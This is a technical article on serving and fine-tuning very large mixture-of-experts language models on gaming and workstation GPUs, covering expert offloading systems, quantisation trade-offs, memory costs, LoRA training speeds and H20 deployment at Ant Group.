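One expert of V4-Flash takes about 13 megabytes, which a fast PCIe link can move in a quarter of a millisecond. But each token needs 258 experts, six in each of the model's 43 layers. Fetching all of them would take 66 milliseconds and limit the speed to 15 tokens per second. On the older PCIe 4.0 links of RTX 3090 and 4090 machines, the limit would be about seven tokens per second.

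Having the processor compute some of the missing experts helps, but it has to read their weights from the same system memory that the card is fetching from. *FreeToken* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) derives that the card should fetch a share of the missing experts equal to PCIe bandwidth divided by the bandwidth at which the processor can work through experts, and leave the rest to the processor. On the paper's RTX 5090 machine, PCIe bandwidth is 53 gigabytes per second and the processor's is 77, so the card should fetch about two-thirds of the missing experts. On a laptop where the figures are 12 and 48, it should fetch a quarter.

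Caching works because successive tokens often use the same experts. When FreeToken needs room on the card, it discards the expert that has gone unused the longest. The 5090 had room for only 11% of V4-Flash's experts, but 61% of the experts FreeToken needed were already on the card. With the older program llama.cpp, which fixes each expert's location when it loads the model, only 11% would have been there.

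AdaOffload, the system that Zheng and colleagues published in November 2026, extends this approach to several cards and several users. It estimates the time for a layer as follows:

layer time ≈ max(processor time, card time + fetched bytes ÷ PCIe bandwidth)

Processor time and card time are how long each takes to compute its own experts. The two work in parallel, so the slower one determines the total time. Giving the card more experts shortens processor time and lengthens card time. The best split is the one where both finish at the same time.

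AdaOffload measures the numbers for this formula on the machine itself. Before serving begins, it runs a layer with many combinations of experts and tokens while all the cards fetch weights at once, because fetching slows the processor down. During use, it samples which experts the current requests need and picks one of 65 possible shares to fetch. With one request, it reached 94.8% of the speed of the best fixed share that Zheng and colleagues found by trial, and with eight requests it reached 99.2%.

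### KTransformers

The best-known earlier system is KTransformers, from Tsinghua University and the company Approaching.AI. In *KTransformers*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2025) first ran the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 with existing techniques on one A100 and two Intel Xeon processors. They got 4.68 tokens per second in decode and 70 in prefill, and the A100 was busy less than 30% of the time.

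Much of the loss was overhead. Fiddler, an earlier program, sent the card over 7,000 commands for each token, and launching them took up 73% of the card's time. KTransformers records the whole sequence of commands once and replays it. For prefill, it uses the matrix circuits in recent Intel processors, which earlier software had run at about 7% of their peak speed. Together, the improvements made decode 1.25 to 4.09 times as fast as in existing systems, and prefill 4.62 to 19.74 times as fast.

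Letting the results of some experts arrive one layer late made decoding on DeepSeek-V3 another third faster, because the CPU can keep working while the card computes attention. The delay slightly changes the model's calculations, and average scores fell by up to 0.5%.

According to its project page, KTransformers supported DeepSeek-V3 and R1 in February 2025 on one 24-gigabyte card with 382 gigabytes of system memory. In January 2026, it supported Kimi K2.5 on the day of the model's release. The project also offers fine-tuning. During decoding, KTransformers keeps a fixed set of experts on the card, which reduced its speed in later comparisons.

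### What one card can do

Yang and colleagues ran V4-Flash at 22 to 25 tokens per second on one RTX 5090 gaming card, 1.5 to 1.9 times as fast as the best competing program. The tests included mathematics problems, repairs to a software repository, and a long session with an email and calendar agent. These speeds are about 70% of the median of 33 tokens per second they cite for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in actual use, though V4-Flash is a smaller model.

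The measured speed is also close enough to the hardware's limits to be believable. Each token needs about 3.4 gigabytes of expert weights, 39% of which are not on the card. Reading those from system memory takes about 17 milliseconds, and the weights on the card take another six, so the ceiling is roughly 42 tokens per second.

That 5090 was in a rented server, which the researchers limited to a few processor threads to imitate a desktop. To check the imitation, they ran a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, on a real gaming desktop, where it was only 4% slower. V4-Flash would also need a desktop with an unusually large amount of memory, such as the 192 gigabytes in theirs.

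A workstation card can run a larger model. The RTX PRO 6000 has 96 gigabytes of memory, three times as much as the 5090. With one of these cards and 512 GiB of system memory, FreeToken ran the 753-billion-parameter GLM-5.2 at 14.9 tokens per second, twice the speed of llama.cpp.

*DALI* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026), from a separate group, reports similar gains from moving experts around while the model runs. Its decode speeds on local PCs averaged 2.16 times those of KTransformers. The tests used smaller and older models, such as Mixtral and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, so the result is better evidence for the method than for the speeds to expect from current models.

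### Several cards and several users

An organisation with a few users needs more than one card, but extra cards do not automatically help. AdaOffload cuts every expert into slices, one per card, so that each PCIe link carries an equal share of the fetched weights. It divides the CPUs' share separately, because each CPU in a two-CPU server has its own memory and reads the other's slowly.

Zheng and colleagues tested AdaOffload on machines with eight L4s, four L4s, two different sets of PRO 6000s, and two B200s, which are Nvidia data-centre chips. They compared it with KTransformers, llama.cpp and Ollama, a popular program for running models at home. All four systems had the same amount of card memory for experts. The table gives AdaOffload's decode speed on mathematics problems as a multiple of the best competitor's.

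| Model | Machines | 1 request | 4 requests | 8 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (284 billion) | L4 and PRO 6000 | 1.30 | 1.88 | 2.47 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (320 billion) | L4 and PRO 6000 | 3.86 | 7.64 | 9.78 |
| GLM-5.2 (753 billion) | two B200s | 6.42 | 17.98 | 22.17 |

The V4-Flash row is the fairest comparison. KTransformers could not run either GLM model in the format used, so the large multiples in the rows below are relative only to llama.cpp and Ollama, which are poor at serving several users at once. In coding tasks, the competing programs nearly always hit the 30-minute session limit because they kept reprocessing long prompts.

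On the machine with L4s, decoding speed for eight simultaneous requests rose from 28.5 tokens per second with one card to 90.8 with eight cards. The paper defines throughput as an average per request, but these figures must be totals. At 28.5 tokens per second for each request, a pass through the model would take 35 milliseconds. An L4 reads 300 gigabytes per second, so reading the weights outside the experts would take most of that time. The few milliseconds left would not be enough to read even one request's 3.4 gigabytes of experts, most of which are in system memory. Each user therefore got about 3.6 tokens per second with one card and 11.4 with eight.

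The CPU mattered most when there were few cards. With the CPU's share of the computing switched off, one L4 reached only 4 tokens per second in total, but eight reached 86.2, almost as many as with the CPU's help. KTransformers became slower with more cards, and with eight cards, AdaOffload was 9.61 times as fast.

Offloading some of V4-Flash's weights to system memory leaves 49 GiB for the KV cache on eight L4s, compared with 5.5 GiB when the cards hold the whole model. Without offloading the weights, a group working with long documents would have to move the KV cache to system memory, and generating each new token requires that cache.

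Neither the L4 nor the PRO 6000 is a gaming card, but an RTX 3090 or 4090 has the same 24 gigabytes of memory as an L4 and about three times the bandwidth, so it should do its share of the work faster. The gain from adding cards is harder to reproduce on an ordinary desktop, because it comes from the eight PCIe links and the memory of a two-processor server. A desktop typically has one full-speed graphics slot and two memory channels with a combined bandwidth of at most 90 gigabytes per second. Getting similar scaling from several gaming cards would require a server or workstation.

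### Models with a trillion parameters or more

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference*, built such a machine with two RTX 5090s, two AMD server processors and 1.15 terabytes of DDR5, the current standard for system memory. Its 24 memory channels have a theoretical bandwidth of 1,228 gigabytes per second, which is higher than that of the memory on an RTX 4090. The machine ran the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 in its original FP8 format at 22.4 tokens per second, and DeepSeek-R1 at 21.5.

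The processors compute all the routed experts during decode, so adding users soon slows everyone down. With two simultaneous requests to R1, the total was 33.6 tokens per second, or 16.8 per user. With six requests, the total was barely higher, and each user got fewer than 6 tokens per second. The machine suits one or two people, or more if they can tolerate slow output.

Hobbyists have used much cheaper hardware. Tom's Hardware's *768GB of cheap Intel Optane DIMM memory sticks used to run 1-trillion-parameter* describes how a Reddit user, APFrisco, ran Kimi K2.5, another trillion-parameter model, on a single RTX 3060 with 12 gigabytes of memory. The machine also had an old Intel Xeon processor, 192 gigabytes of DDR4 memory and 768 gigabytes of Optane, a discontinued Intel product that fits in memory slots but is two to three times slower than ordinary memory. The DDR4 served as a cache for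 the Optane. The model ran at about 4 tokens per second.

Kimi K3 is almost three times as large. According to Daily News' *First Kimi K3 benchmark on home lab achieves 4 tokens per second*, a user ran a 2-bit version on two RTX 5090s with 768 gigabytes of DDR5, also at about 4 tokens per second. The choice of card matters little here because generating each token requires reading about 32 gigabytes of weights, nearly all from system memory, even with K3's 104 billion active parameters compressed to about two and a half bits each. Decoding sped up during the run, possibly because the computer was still loading weights from disk at the start.

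Models run much more slowly when a build lacks enough memory or finished software. Daily News' *Running the 2.8T Kimi-k3 Model Locally via llama.cpp* describes a workstation with 512 gigabytes of memory and two RTX 6000 cards that produced 0.23 tokens per second on an unfinished version of llama.cpp. Other builds deliberately read experts from a solid-state drive. Willison (2026) lists several, including Kimi K2.5 on a laptop with 96 gigabytes of memory and the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 on an iPhone at 0.6 tokens per second. A post on Hugging Face describes K3 itself running this way at about 0.32 tokens per second. Large models can therefore run on very limited hardware, but these speeds are too slow for long tasks.

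An agent that writes 20,000 tokens during a task needs 83 minutes at 4 tokens per second, 11 minutes at 30, and just over 3 minutes at 100. The table applies the same calculation to the measured systems, excluding the time for reading prompts and running tools.

| Cards and system memory | Model | Tokens per second, per request | Time for 20,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One RTX 5090, 180 GiB | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22 to 25 | 13 to 15 minutes |
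| Two RTX 5090s, 1.15 TB | Kimi K2 in FP8 | 22.4 | 15 minutes |
| One PRO 6000, 512 GiB | GLM-5.2 | 14.9 | 22 minutes |
| Eight L4s, eight requests at once | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | about 11 | 29 minutes |
| One RTX 3060, 768 GB of Optane | Kimi K2.5 | about 4 | 83 minutes |
| Two RTX 5090s, 768 GB | Kimi K3 in 2-bit form | about 4 | 83 minutes |

Eighty-three minutes is too slow for conversation but acceptable for an overnight job. At that rate, a computer running continuously could finish 17 such tasks a day.

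### Long prompts

Agents read far more than they write, so prefill can take longer than decode. In Zheng and colleagues' coding tests, the median task description alone was 9,339 tokens long. The K3 home build, which read 50 to 70 tokens per second, would have needed two to three minutes to read that before writing anything. In Yang and colleagues' tests, coding sessions grew to around 60,000 tokens, which the same build would need 14 to 20 minutes to read.

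Offloading makes prefill slow because a long prompt uses nearly every expert in every layer. If the processor runs the experts, its low arithmetic speed limits prefill. KTransformers, using Intel's matrix circuits, reached about 500 tokens per second on the 4-bit DeepSeek-V3. If the card runs them, all the expert weights must cross the PCIe link. For V4-Flash, Yang and colleagues put this transfer at about two seconds with a 5090, five with a 3090 or 4090, and ten or more on many laptops. FreeToken makes the transfer once for each block of up to about 8,000 tokens, so the delay is noticeable for a short question but is spread over many more tokens in a long document.

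Newer systems fetch the next layer's experts while the card computes the current layer. Wang and colleagues used this method to reach 1,200 tokens per second with one RTX 5090 and 1,800 with two, and could read prompts of 32,000 and 45,000 tokens, respectively, in 30 seconds. AdaOffload uses the method only when the prompt is long enough to justify moving all the experts, which meant more than 300 tokens on one test machine and 400 on another.

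Many agents delete old reasoning or tool results to save space, which forces the program running the model to reread everything after the deletion. The problem is worse with some models, including V4-Flash, because parts of their memory of the text cannot be cut at an arbitrary point. FreeToken saves its state where agents usually cut, such as at the start of a tool result. Its longest wait for a first token was under 44 seconds, while KTransformers once took 946 seconds. The agent program OpenClaw normally times out after 120 seconds without a response, so a long wait can make a task fail.

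### What low-bit quantisation costs

Storing the newest large models in four bits doesn't reduce their quality, since the developers of DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 already publish the experts in four bits. Owners of small machines have to use fewer bits. Unsloth compresses open models, and its guide *Kimi K3* compares several compressed versions of that model with the original.

| Version of Kimi K3 | File size | Perplexity | Same most likely token as the original |
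|---|---|---|---|
| Original precision | 1,560 GB | 1.46 | 100% |
| 2-bit, larger | 861 GB | 1.74 | 90.4% |
| 2-bit, smaller | 711 GB | 2.13 | 84.1% |
| 1-bit, larger | 649 GB | 2.36 | 81.2% |
| 1-bit, smaller | 594 GB | 2.58 | 78.9% |

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better. A value of 2 is equivalent to choosing between two equally likely tokens at every step. The names in the table slightly overstate the compression. The smallest "1-bit" file averages 1.7 bits per parameter because Unsloth keeps the more sensitive parts at higher precision.

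The larger 2-bit version's top choice differs from the original's for about one token in ten. Many of those differences will be harmless, such as one synonym for another. But a 20,000-token task would contain about 1,900 of them, and each token the model writes can affect the ones that follow. The test compares predictions on a fixed text, so it doesn't measure how often these differences ruin the result. The benchmark scores in Unsloth's guide don't either, because they are for the original model. I expect long agent tasks to suffer more than short answers.

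The skill of whoever compresses the model also matters. Unsloth found that another group's 725-gigabyte, 2-bit version of K3 had a perplexity of 96, which makes it useless. Unsloth has a stake in such comparisons, but a gap that wide is hard to explain by the choice of test.

A buyer should also compare a compressed large model with an uncompressed smaller one. The larger 2-bit K3 needs about as much memory as the unmodified DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which takes 865 gigabytes. It would not fit in the K3 home build, which has 832 gigabytes including both cards. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash needs only 511 gigabytes at full quality. It uses 16 billion parameters per token in decode, compared with 104 billion for K3, so it should run several times faster. It is probably the better choice for coding and agent work on a machine of that size. K3 may still be worth its slower speed for questions that depend on specialist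 knowledge, if compression preserves that knowledge.

Low-bit versions of older large models can run on ordinary desktops. Unsloth's *Kimi K2.5* offers a 240-gigabyte version, which uses under two bits per parameter, and estimates that it runs at about 10 tokens per second with one 24-gigabyte card and 256 gigabytes of system memory. DeepSeek-R1's original weights are in FP8, and a 4-bit version reduces the memory needed to 404 gigabytes. Wang and colleagues ran the 4-bit version at 28 tokens per second, compared with 21.5 for the original, with some loss of accuracy.

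### The price of memory, and cards with more of it

All these builds replace expensive card memory with cheaper system memory, so their cost depends heavily on the price of system memory. Wang and colleagues put DDR5 at about $3 per gigabyte and the high-bandwidth memory in data-centre chips at $30. At $3 per gigabyte, the 768 gigabytes in the K3 build would cost about $2,300, and the 1.15 terabytes in Wang and colleagues' own build would cost about $3,500.

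Those prices are out of date because memory became much more expensive from late 2025. Zheng and colleagues name rising memory prices as an obstacle to running models privately. The builder of the Optane machine chose a discontinued product because it cost "much less than what the equivalent DRAM capacity would cost", DRAM being ordinary system memory. Each additional dollar per gigabyte adds $768 to a machine like the K3 build. Above roughly $5.20 per gigabyte, its system memory costs more than its two RTX 5090s did at their launch price of $1,999 each. At $10, the memory alone costs nearly $7,700, which is a lot of money for 4 tokens per second, though still far below the $200,000 to $400,000 that Zhu and colleagues give for a server with H100s.

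Another way to get more memory is to modify the card. Workshops in China take the graphics chip from an RTX 4090, mount it on a new board with twice as many memory chips, and sell the result as a 48-gigabyte card. The arithmetic speed stays the same. Four of these cards could hold all of V4-Flash with room for a KV cache, which would take seven ordinary 4090s. In a machine with a single card, the extra 24 gigabytes would hold another 16% of V4-Flash's experts, leaving fewer to fetch or run on the processor. Buyers take on the risk, since Nvidia does not support these cards and their reliability depends on the workshop's soldering.

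## Fine-tuning large open models on gaming cards

Two modified RTX 4090s can fine-tune DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model from December 2024, if the computer has about 1.3 terabytes of system memory. The method combines LoRA with the kind of offloading used to serve large models on gaming cards. It processes about 40 tokens per second, fast enough for a few million tokens of training text but far too slow for a billion.

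### LoRA with the experts in system memory

In a large MoE model, nearly all the weights that LoRA freezes belong to routed experts. Zhang's *LLM Serving on Heterogeneous Hardware* attributes about 654 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters to routed experts and about 17 billion to everything else. Those 17 billion take 34 gigabytes in BF16, which two gaming cards can hold. The experts stay in system memory and run on the CPU.

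A training step works like this:

1. For each layer, the card computes attention, including the adapters, and picks the experts for each token.
2. The processor runs those experts and returns the results. The program saves the intermediate values that the backward pass will need.
3. After the last layer, the program compares the model's predictions with the training text. It then goes back through the layers and computes how the error depends on each one.
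4. The optimiser changes the adapters and leaves all other weights alone.

Frozen experts still take work in the third step. A layer with an adapter computes *y* = *Wx* + *BAx*, where *W* is the frozen matrix and *B* and *A* are the thin trained ones. If *g* is the gradient of the error with respect to *y*, the backward pass needs:

- gradient for *x* = *W*ᵀ*g* + *A*ᵀ*B*ᵀ*g*
- gradient for *B* = *g*(*Ax*)ᵀ
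- gradient for *A* = (*B*ᵀ*g*)*x*ᵀ

Full fine-tuning would also need *gx*ᵀ, a matrix as large as *W* itself, for every *W* in the model. LoRA doesn't need this matrix or the optimiser state for *W*. It still needs *W*ᵀ*g* to compute gradients for the adapters in earlier layers, so the processor has to use every expert's weights again in the backward pass.

KVCache-AI's *KTransformers Fine-Tuning × LLaMA-Factory Integration* describes how the makers of the offloading program KTransformers built this. KTransformers stores a transposed copy of each expert when it loads the model, so it doesn't have to rearrange the weights at every step. With several cards, it assigns different layers to each. Ordinary training software would try to copy the whole model to each card, which is impossible at this size.

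Keeping popular experts on the card helps a lot when serving one user but does little for training. For a 512-token sequence, the router makes 4,096 selections among the 256 experts in each layer, an average of 16 per expert. Nearly every expert gets used, so the processor must read almost the entire model in both the forward and backward passes.

### What KTransformers has tuned

KVCache-AI ran its main test on two 48-gigabyte RTX 4090s and an Intel Xeon server processor. LLaMA-Factory, an open-source program for fine-tuning, managed the data and settings. Each step covered 16 sequences of 512 tokens and took 203 seconds, or 40.35 tokens per second. The table also gives Zhang's figures for two other models and the time one pass over a data set would take at each speed.

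| Model | Card memory | System memory | Tokens per second | 5 million tokens | 1 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite (14 billion) | 5 to 6 GB | 30 GB | 228 to 530 | 3 to 6 hours | 22 to 51 days |
| Qwen3-235B | 16 GB | 455 GB | 34.4 | 40 hours | 336 days |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion) | 70 GB | 1.2 to 1.3 TB | 40.35 | 34 hours | 287 days |
| Kimi K2 (1 trillion) | 81 GB | 2.1 TB | 36.55 | 38 hours | 317 days |

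Each model uses about two bytes of system memory per parameter, which is enough for an expert and its transposed copy if both are in INT8. The three larger models run at nearly the same speed, although Kimi K2 is over four times the size of Qwen3-235B. The experts should take only about 50 of the 203 seconds in a DeepSeek-V3 step, based on KVCache-AI's formula and measurements, so better software could probably make the step much faster. V2-Lite has a range because KVCache-AI reports two speeds for it without explaining the difference.

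The KTransformers project page from Chen and colleagues lists a January 2026 tutorial for fine-tuning Kimi K2.5. The model is about the same size as K2, so going by the K2 figures, fine-tuning it needs four ordinary 24-gigabyte RTX 4090s and about 2 terabytes of system memory. In one of Zhang's K2 runs, 200 gigabytes of that memory was swap space on a disk.

KVCache-AI put the adapters on the attention layers, with a rank (inner width) of 8. It tuned V3 on three kinds of text: dialogue in the voice of a cat-girl character, translations in an exaggerated Western style, and medical questions from African countries. For the dialogue, it gave only sample answers from before and after tuning. It scored the translations and short medical answers by how many words and phrases they shared with reference answers. V3's accuracy on multiple-choice medical questions rose from 58% to 79% after tuning.

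Some of that gain may have come from learning the answer format. The smaller V2-Lite scored 6% on the same questions before tuning and 48% afterwards. Guessing would score higher than 6% even with ten options per question, and a model that scores below chance is usually failing to answer in the expected form. KVCache-AI describes its tests as evidence that the system works, since most used a single data set of at most 20,000 examples. I think they do show that, but they are little evidence of how good a model someone could make this way.

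### Support for 2026 models

The KTransformers developers rebuilt the fine-tuning code in April 2026. According to the release notes, the new version is 6 to 12 times as fast as ZeRO-Offload, an older offloading method, and uses about half the system memory of the previous version. If that saving held for every model, DeepSeek-V3 would need around 650 gigabytes, Kimi K2 about 1 terabyte and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 1.6 terabytes. Kimi K3 would need 2.8 terabytes, which is a lot even for a server.

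Chen and colleagues' page lists 3.7 iterations per second for DeepSeek-V3 on four RTX 4090s but doesn't define an iteration, so this new speed is hard to compare with the 40 tokens per second from 2025. An iteration can't be a 512-token sequence processed by the same method, because the experts alone would then need about 200 teraFLOP/s from the processors, and KVCache-AI measured about 18. The 2025 figure is therefore still the best one for planning, though it is probably pessimistic.

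For models released in 2026, the documented examples are smaller. KTransformers' *KT-FT Fine-Tuning and Inference Loop* (2026) covers training Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and serving the result. It also shows that a server using offloaded adapters must keep all routed experts on the CPU and turn off the features that move them to the card. Models tuned this way therefore lose much of the speed that offloading systems have gained in serving.

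*DeepSeek-V4 Training Support*, a guide for the fine-tuning program Swift, includes a LoRA script for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on eight GPUs. The script can merge the adapter into the weights, which avoids the serving problem. But even at one byte per parameter, the weights alone take 284 gigabytes, or about 36 per card. That rules out the RTX 4090 and 5090 without added memory.

### Where the method stops being usable

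Suppose a company wants a model to answer customers in the company's style and has 10,000 sample answers of 500 tokens each, or 5 million tokens in total. At 40.35 tokens per second, one pass through them takes about 34 hours, and the three passes in KTransformers' example settings take a little over four days.

A developer might want to train on a billion tokens to teach a model a new language or a large body of technical literature, but a single pass would take 287 days. Major models are released more often than that, so the base model would be out of date before training finished. The practical limit for one machine is probably 10 to 50 million tokens, which take three days to two weeks.

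These limits come partly from computing the experts on the CPU. Fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3 at 40 tokens per second takes only about 6 teraFLOP/s of useful arithmetic, while one RTX 4090 can do 165 in BF16. An alternative is to send the weights to the cards one layer at a time and use each layer for a very large batch of tokens, since the transfer takes the same time whatever the batch size.

*Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with RoundPipe* (2026) used this idea to LoRA-tune a 235-billion-parameter MoE model on eight RTX 4090s. On every model it tested, from 1.7 billion parameters up, the 4090s reached at least 76% of the throughput of existing systems on eight A800s, the version of the A100 that Nvidia made for China, despite having far less memory.

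Adding cards brings less than proportional gains because they all share the same system memory. *SlideDP* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured 15.6 gigabytes per second when one GPU copied a layer and 8.7 for each of two copying at once. At the combined rate of about 17 gigabytes per second, moving DeepSeek-V3's experts to the cards twice, once for the forward pass and once for the backward pass, would take 150 seconds. With 100,000 tokens in each step, training would run at about 670 tokens per second, and a billion tokens would take 17 days. This projection relies on a measurement from a data-centre server, and a model of V3's size would bring problems of its own. Still, it suggests that the 287 days are due more to one program's design than to a hard limit of the cards.

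Streaming can also make full-parameter tuning possible if there is enough system memory. SlideDP updated all 72 billion weights of Qwen2.5-72B on a workstation with four RTX 4090s. At 16 bytes per parameter, that takes about 1.15 terabytes, nearly all of it system memory. *MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reached 120 billion parameters on a single H200 with 1.5 terabytes of system memory. The same approach would need over 10 terabytes for DeepSeek-V3.

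### Tuning a smaller model

A smaller model is often the sensible choice, since it can learn a style about as well as a large one, though it can't make up for missing knowledge. In KVCache-AI's translation test, the tuned 14-billion-parameter V2-Lite scored 11.2 on the strictest measure of shared phrases, compared with 11.5 for the tuned V3, and needed only 6 gigabytes of card memory. On the medical multiple-choice questions, V3 scored 79% and V2-Lite 48%.

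Unsloth (2026) reports tuning OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with 12.8 gigabytes of card memory. Tuning Qwen3-30B-A3B using LoRA with 16-bit weights takes 63 gigabytes, too much for any gaming card without offloading or quantisation. *Profiling LoRA/QLoRA Fine-Tuning Efficiency on Consumer GPUs* (2025) measured 360 to 628 tokens per second for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on an RTX 4060, an inexpensive card. At those speeds, training on 5 million tokens takes two to four hours.

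Full-parameter tuning takes a lot of memory even for small MoE models, because every expert needs a gradient. In *Sonar-MoE*, Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026) found that tuning the 6.9-billion-parameter OLMoE took 55.6 gigabytes, even with weights, gradients and optimiser state all in BF16. Their method updates each layer's experts as soon as the backward pass reaches them, then frees the gradients. This cut peak memory to 43.6 gigabytes, which would fit on a modified 48-gigabyte RTX 4090. A smaller IBM model fell from 26.9 to about 21 gigabytes, which would fit on an ordinary RTX 4090.

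### Renting a LoRA service

The owner of a gaming card can also pay someone else to tune the largest models. Fireworks' *Make Kimi K3 Yours* describes a service, in private preview, that trains LoRA adapters for Kimi K3 on shared GPUs and charges by the token. A small reinforcement learning run of about 20 steps and 860,000 training tokens costs about $65 and takes 30 to 60 minutes.

At that rate, 5 million tokens would cost about $380 and a billion about $76,000. Training on ready-made examples should cost less, since the $65 includes generating answers. At $10 per gigabyte, 1.3 terabytes of system memory costs $13,000, not counting the processor and cards. Renting is cheaper for anyone who tunes a model only occasionally. K3 is also much stronger than V3.

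A hosted fine-tuning service is cheap because many customers can share one copy of the base weights. Each adapter takes only megabytes, and the server applies the right one to each request. But the customer depends on a company that can refuse access, see the training data or withdraw the service. Offloading on one's own machine is slow and expensive but needs nobody else's approval, which matters because fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards.

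### Pooling cards over the internet

People with one card each could pool their cards, with each card holding a few layers of the model. About thirty RTX 4090s could hold DeepSeek-V3 in FP8, with a few more for working memory. Petals, an open-source project from 2022, works similarly. Volunteers host parts of a large model, and users can train small added parameters through the volunteers' machines.

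LoRA needs little bandwidth in such a pool. For each token, a machine passes on 7,168 numbers, or about 14 kilobytes in BF16, and later sends back a gradient of the same size. A home connection with an upload speed of 100 megabits per second could carry both for about 440 tokens per second, more than ten times the speed of the KTransformers test. The delay between machines matters less in training than in conversation, because the machines can work on many sequences at once.

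Reliability is a bigger problem. If any machine in the chain disconnects, the others must wait until a replacement has loaded the same layers, and a faulty or malicious participant could corrupt the results. Full-parameter training is much less suited to home connections. If groups of machines each trained a copy of V3 and exchanged complete gradients, one exchange would involve 1.3 terabytes, which would take a single 100-megabit connection 30 hours to send. Dividing the work among machines and compressing the gradients would shorten that.

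Pooling gaming cards works better when they are in one place. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes a 2-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on a cluster of RTX 5090s, for less than $5,090 according to the paper's title. The team could not get Nvidia's Blackwell data-centre chips because of policy and cost. It reports about 73% utilisation by its own mixed-precision measure, but says this was possible because the model was small. The cards lack NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs, and have less memory than data-centre chips.

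### Why reinforcement learning is harder

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training text, and generation is the slow part on a machine that relies on offloading. LMSYS's Kimi K3 run generated 64 answers per step, each up to 4,096 tokens long, for a total of up to about 262,000 tokens per step.

The machine with two RTX 5090s that Wang and colleagues built for serving generated 33.6 tokens per second in total with DeepSeek-R1, which is the same size as V3. At that rate, generating 262,000 tokens would take 2.2 hours, and training on them at the KTransformers speed would take another 1.8 hours. Repeating both stages for the 60 steps of the K3 run would take up to ten days, even with a model a quarter the size of K3. The K3 run itself took 12 hours on LMSYS's 64 GB300s.

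Ten days may be tolerable, but 4,096 tokens is short for a reasoning model. With answers of 50,000 tokens, each step would take two days and the whole run four months. Agent tasks would take even longer because the tools also need time to run.

Memory is also tighter, because the machine needs one version of the model to generate answers and another to train. LMSYS had to alternate between the two even on chips with 277 GiB each, because generation peaked at about 225 GiB per chip and the trainer started at about 155 GiB. The two versions must also behave alike, since training assumes that the answers came from the model being updated. LMSYS generated answers with four-bit weights and found that the difference from its BF16 trainer stayed small throughout. A 2-bit version would save more memory, but the mismatch would probably be much larger.

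Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids most of this by training the model on pairs of answers collected in advance, one better than the other. The model learns only from these answers, so it can't try new approaches and discover which ones work. *KTransformers' DPO Training with LLaMA-Factory* explains how to run DPO with offloading.

### When LoRA is enough

LoRA restricts the change in each weight matrix to a few directions, which can limit the model when it has a lot to learn.

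In Fireworks' experience, LoRA is good enough for tone, format, tool use and most single tasks, where the model mainly has to combine abilities it already has. Even a rank of 1 can noticeably change behaviour. In one Fireworks test, K3 had to cross a grid without stepping into a hole. It succeeded about half the time at first and almost every time after a few dozen training steps. Fireworks recommends full-parameter training for many unrelated tasks at once, for broad distillation (training on another model's output), and for a new language or field. It sells both kinds of training, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate what LoRA can do, but it gives no scores from a direct comparison.

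The K3 run on mathematics fits this account. LMSYS got its large gain in the contest score from only 3,840 scored answers. Each score carries very little information, so even a small adapter can store what the model learns from thousands of them. A billion tokens of unfamiliar text contain far more to learn, so a low rank is more likely to limit how much of it the model learns.

Which parts of the model get adapters could also matter. KVCache-AI's original design for V3 did not train the routed experts, which hold 97% of the parameters. The 2026 version of KTransformers can also train adapters on the experts, which should help the model learn new facts. None of these groups ran full-parameter training on the same model and data, so their results can't show how much quality was lost by using LoRA.

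Owners of gaming cards rarely have to choose between LoRA and full fine-tuning for the largest models. LoRA is likely to fall short mostly on jobs with hundreds of millions of tokens or more, and offloaded training is too slow for jobs of that size.

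## Serving and fine-tuning on the Nvidia H20

The H20 has about a seventh of the arithmetic speed of the H800, the version of the H100 that Nvidia sold in China until late 2023, but its memory is larger and faster. Chinese companies bought H20s in large numbers before Nvidia needed a licence to ship them. Ant Group, the company behind the payment app Alipay, runs very large clusters of them, and its engineers have published two detailed accounts of serving DeepSeek's biggest models on the chip.

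### Strong memory, weak arithmetic

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Together with SGLang*, the first of these accounts, compare the two chips:

| | H20 | H800 | H20 relative to H800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 arithmetic (teraFLOP/s) | 148 | 989 | 15% |
| FP8 arithmetic (teraFLOP/s) | 296 | 1,979 | 15% |
| Memory (GB) | 96 | 80 | 120% |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 4,000 | 3,352 | 119% |
| NVLink bandwidth (GB/s) | 900 | 400 | 225% |
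| Network cards (Gb/s) | 4 × 400 | 8 × 400 | 50% |

A later version of the H20 has 141 gigabytes of memory and about 4,800 GB/s of bandwidth, with the same arithmetic speed.

In FP8, the H20 can do 74 operations for every byte it fetches from memory, and the H800 can do 590. Decoding a single request takes only about two operations per byte, so memory bandwidth limits its speed on both chips. The H20 has more bandwidth, so it should decode slightly faster than the H800.

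The H20 reaches its arithmetic limit when it uses each weight it reads from memory for about 37 tokens, and the H800 reaches its limit at about 295. Between those limits, larger batches keep speeding up the H800 but help the H20 little. In prefill, a chip can use each weight for hundreds or thousands of tokens, so the H800 can be up to 6.7 times as fast as the H20.

### DeepSeek-R1 at Ant Group

Ant Group served the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 on machines with eight 96-gigabyte H20s each, using separate machines for prefill and decode. With prompts of 4,096 tokens, a prefill machine processed 16,500 tokens per second and a decode machine generated 5,700. R1 uses 37 billion parameters per token, so the prefill rate is about half of what the machine's peak FP8 speed would allow, and better software could at most double it.

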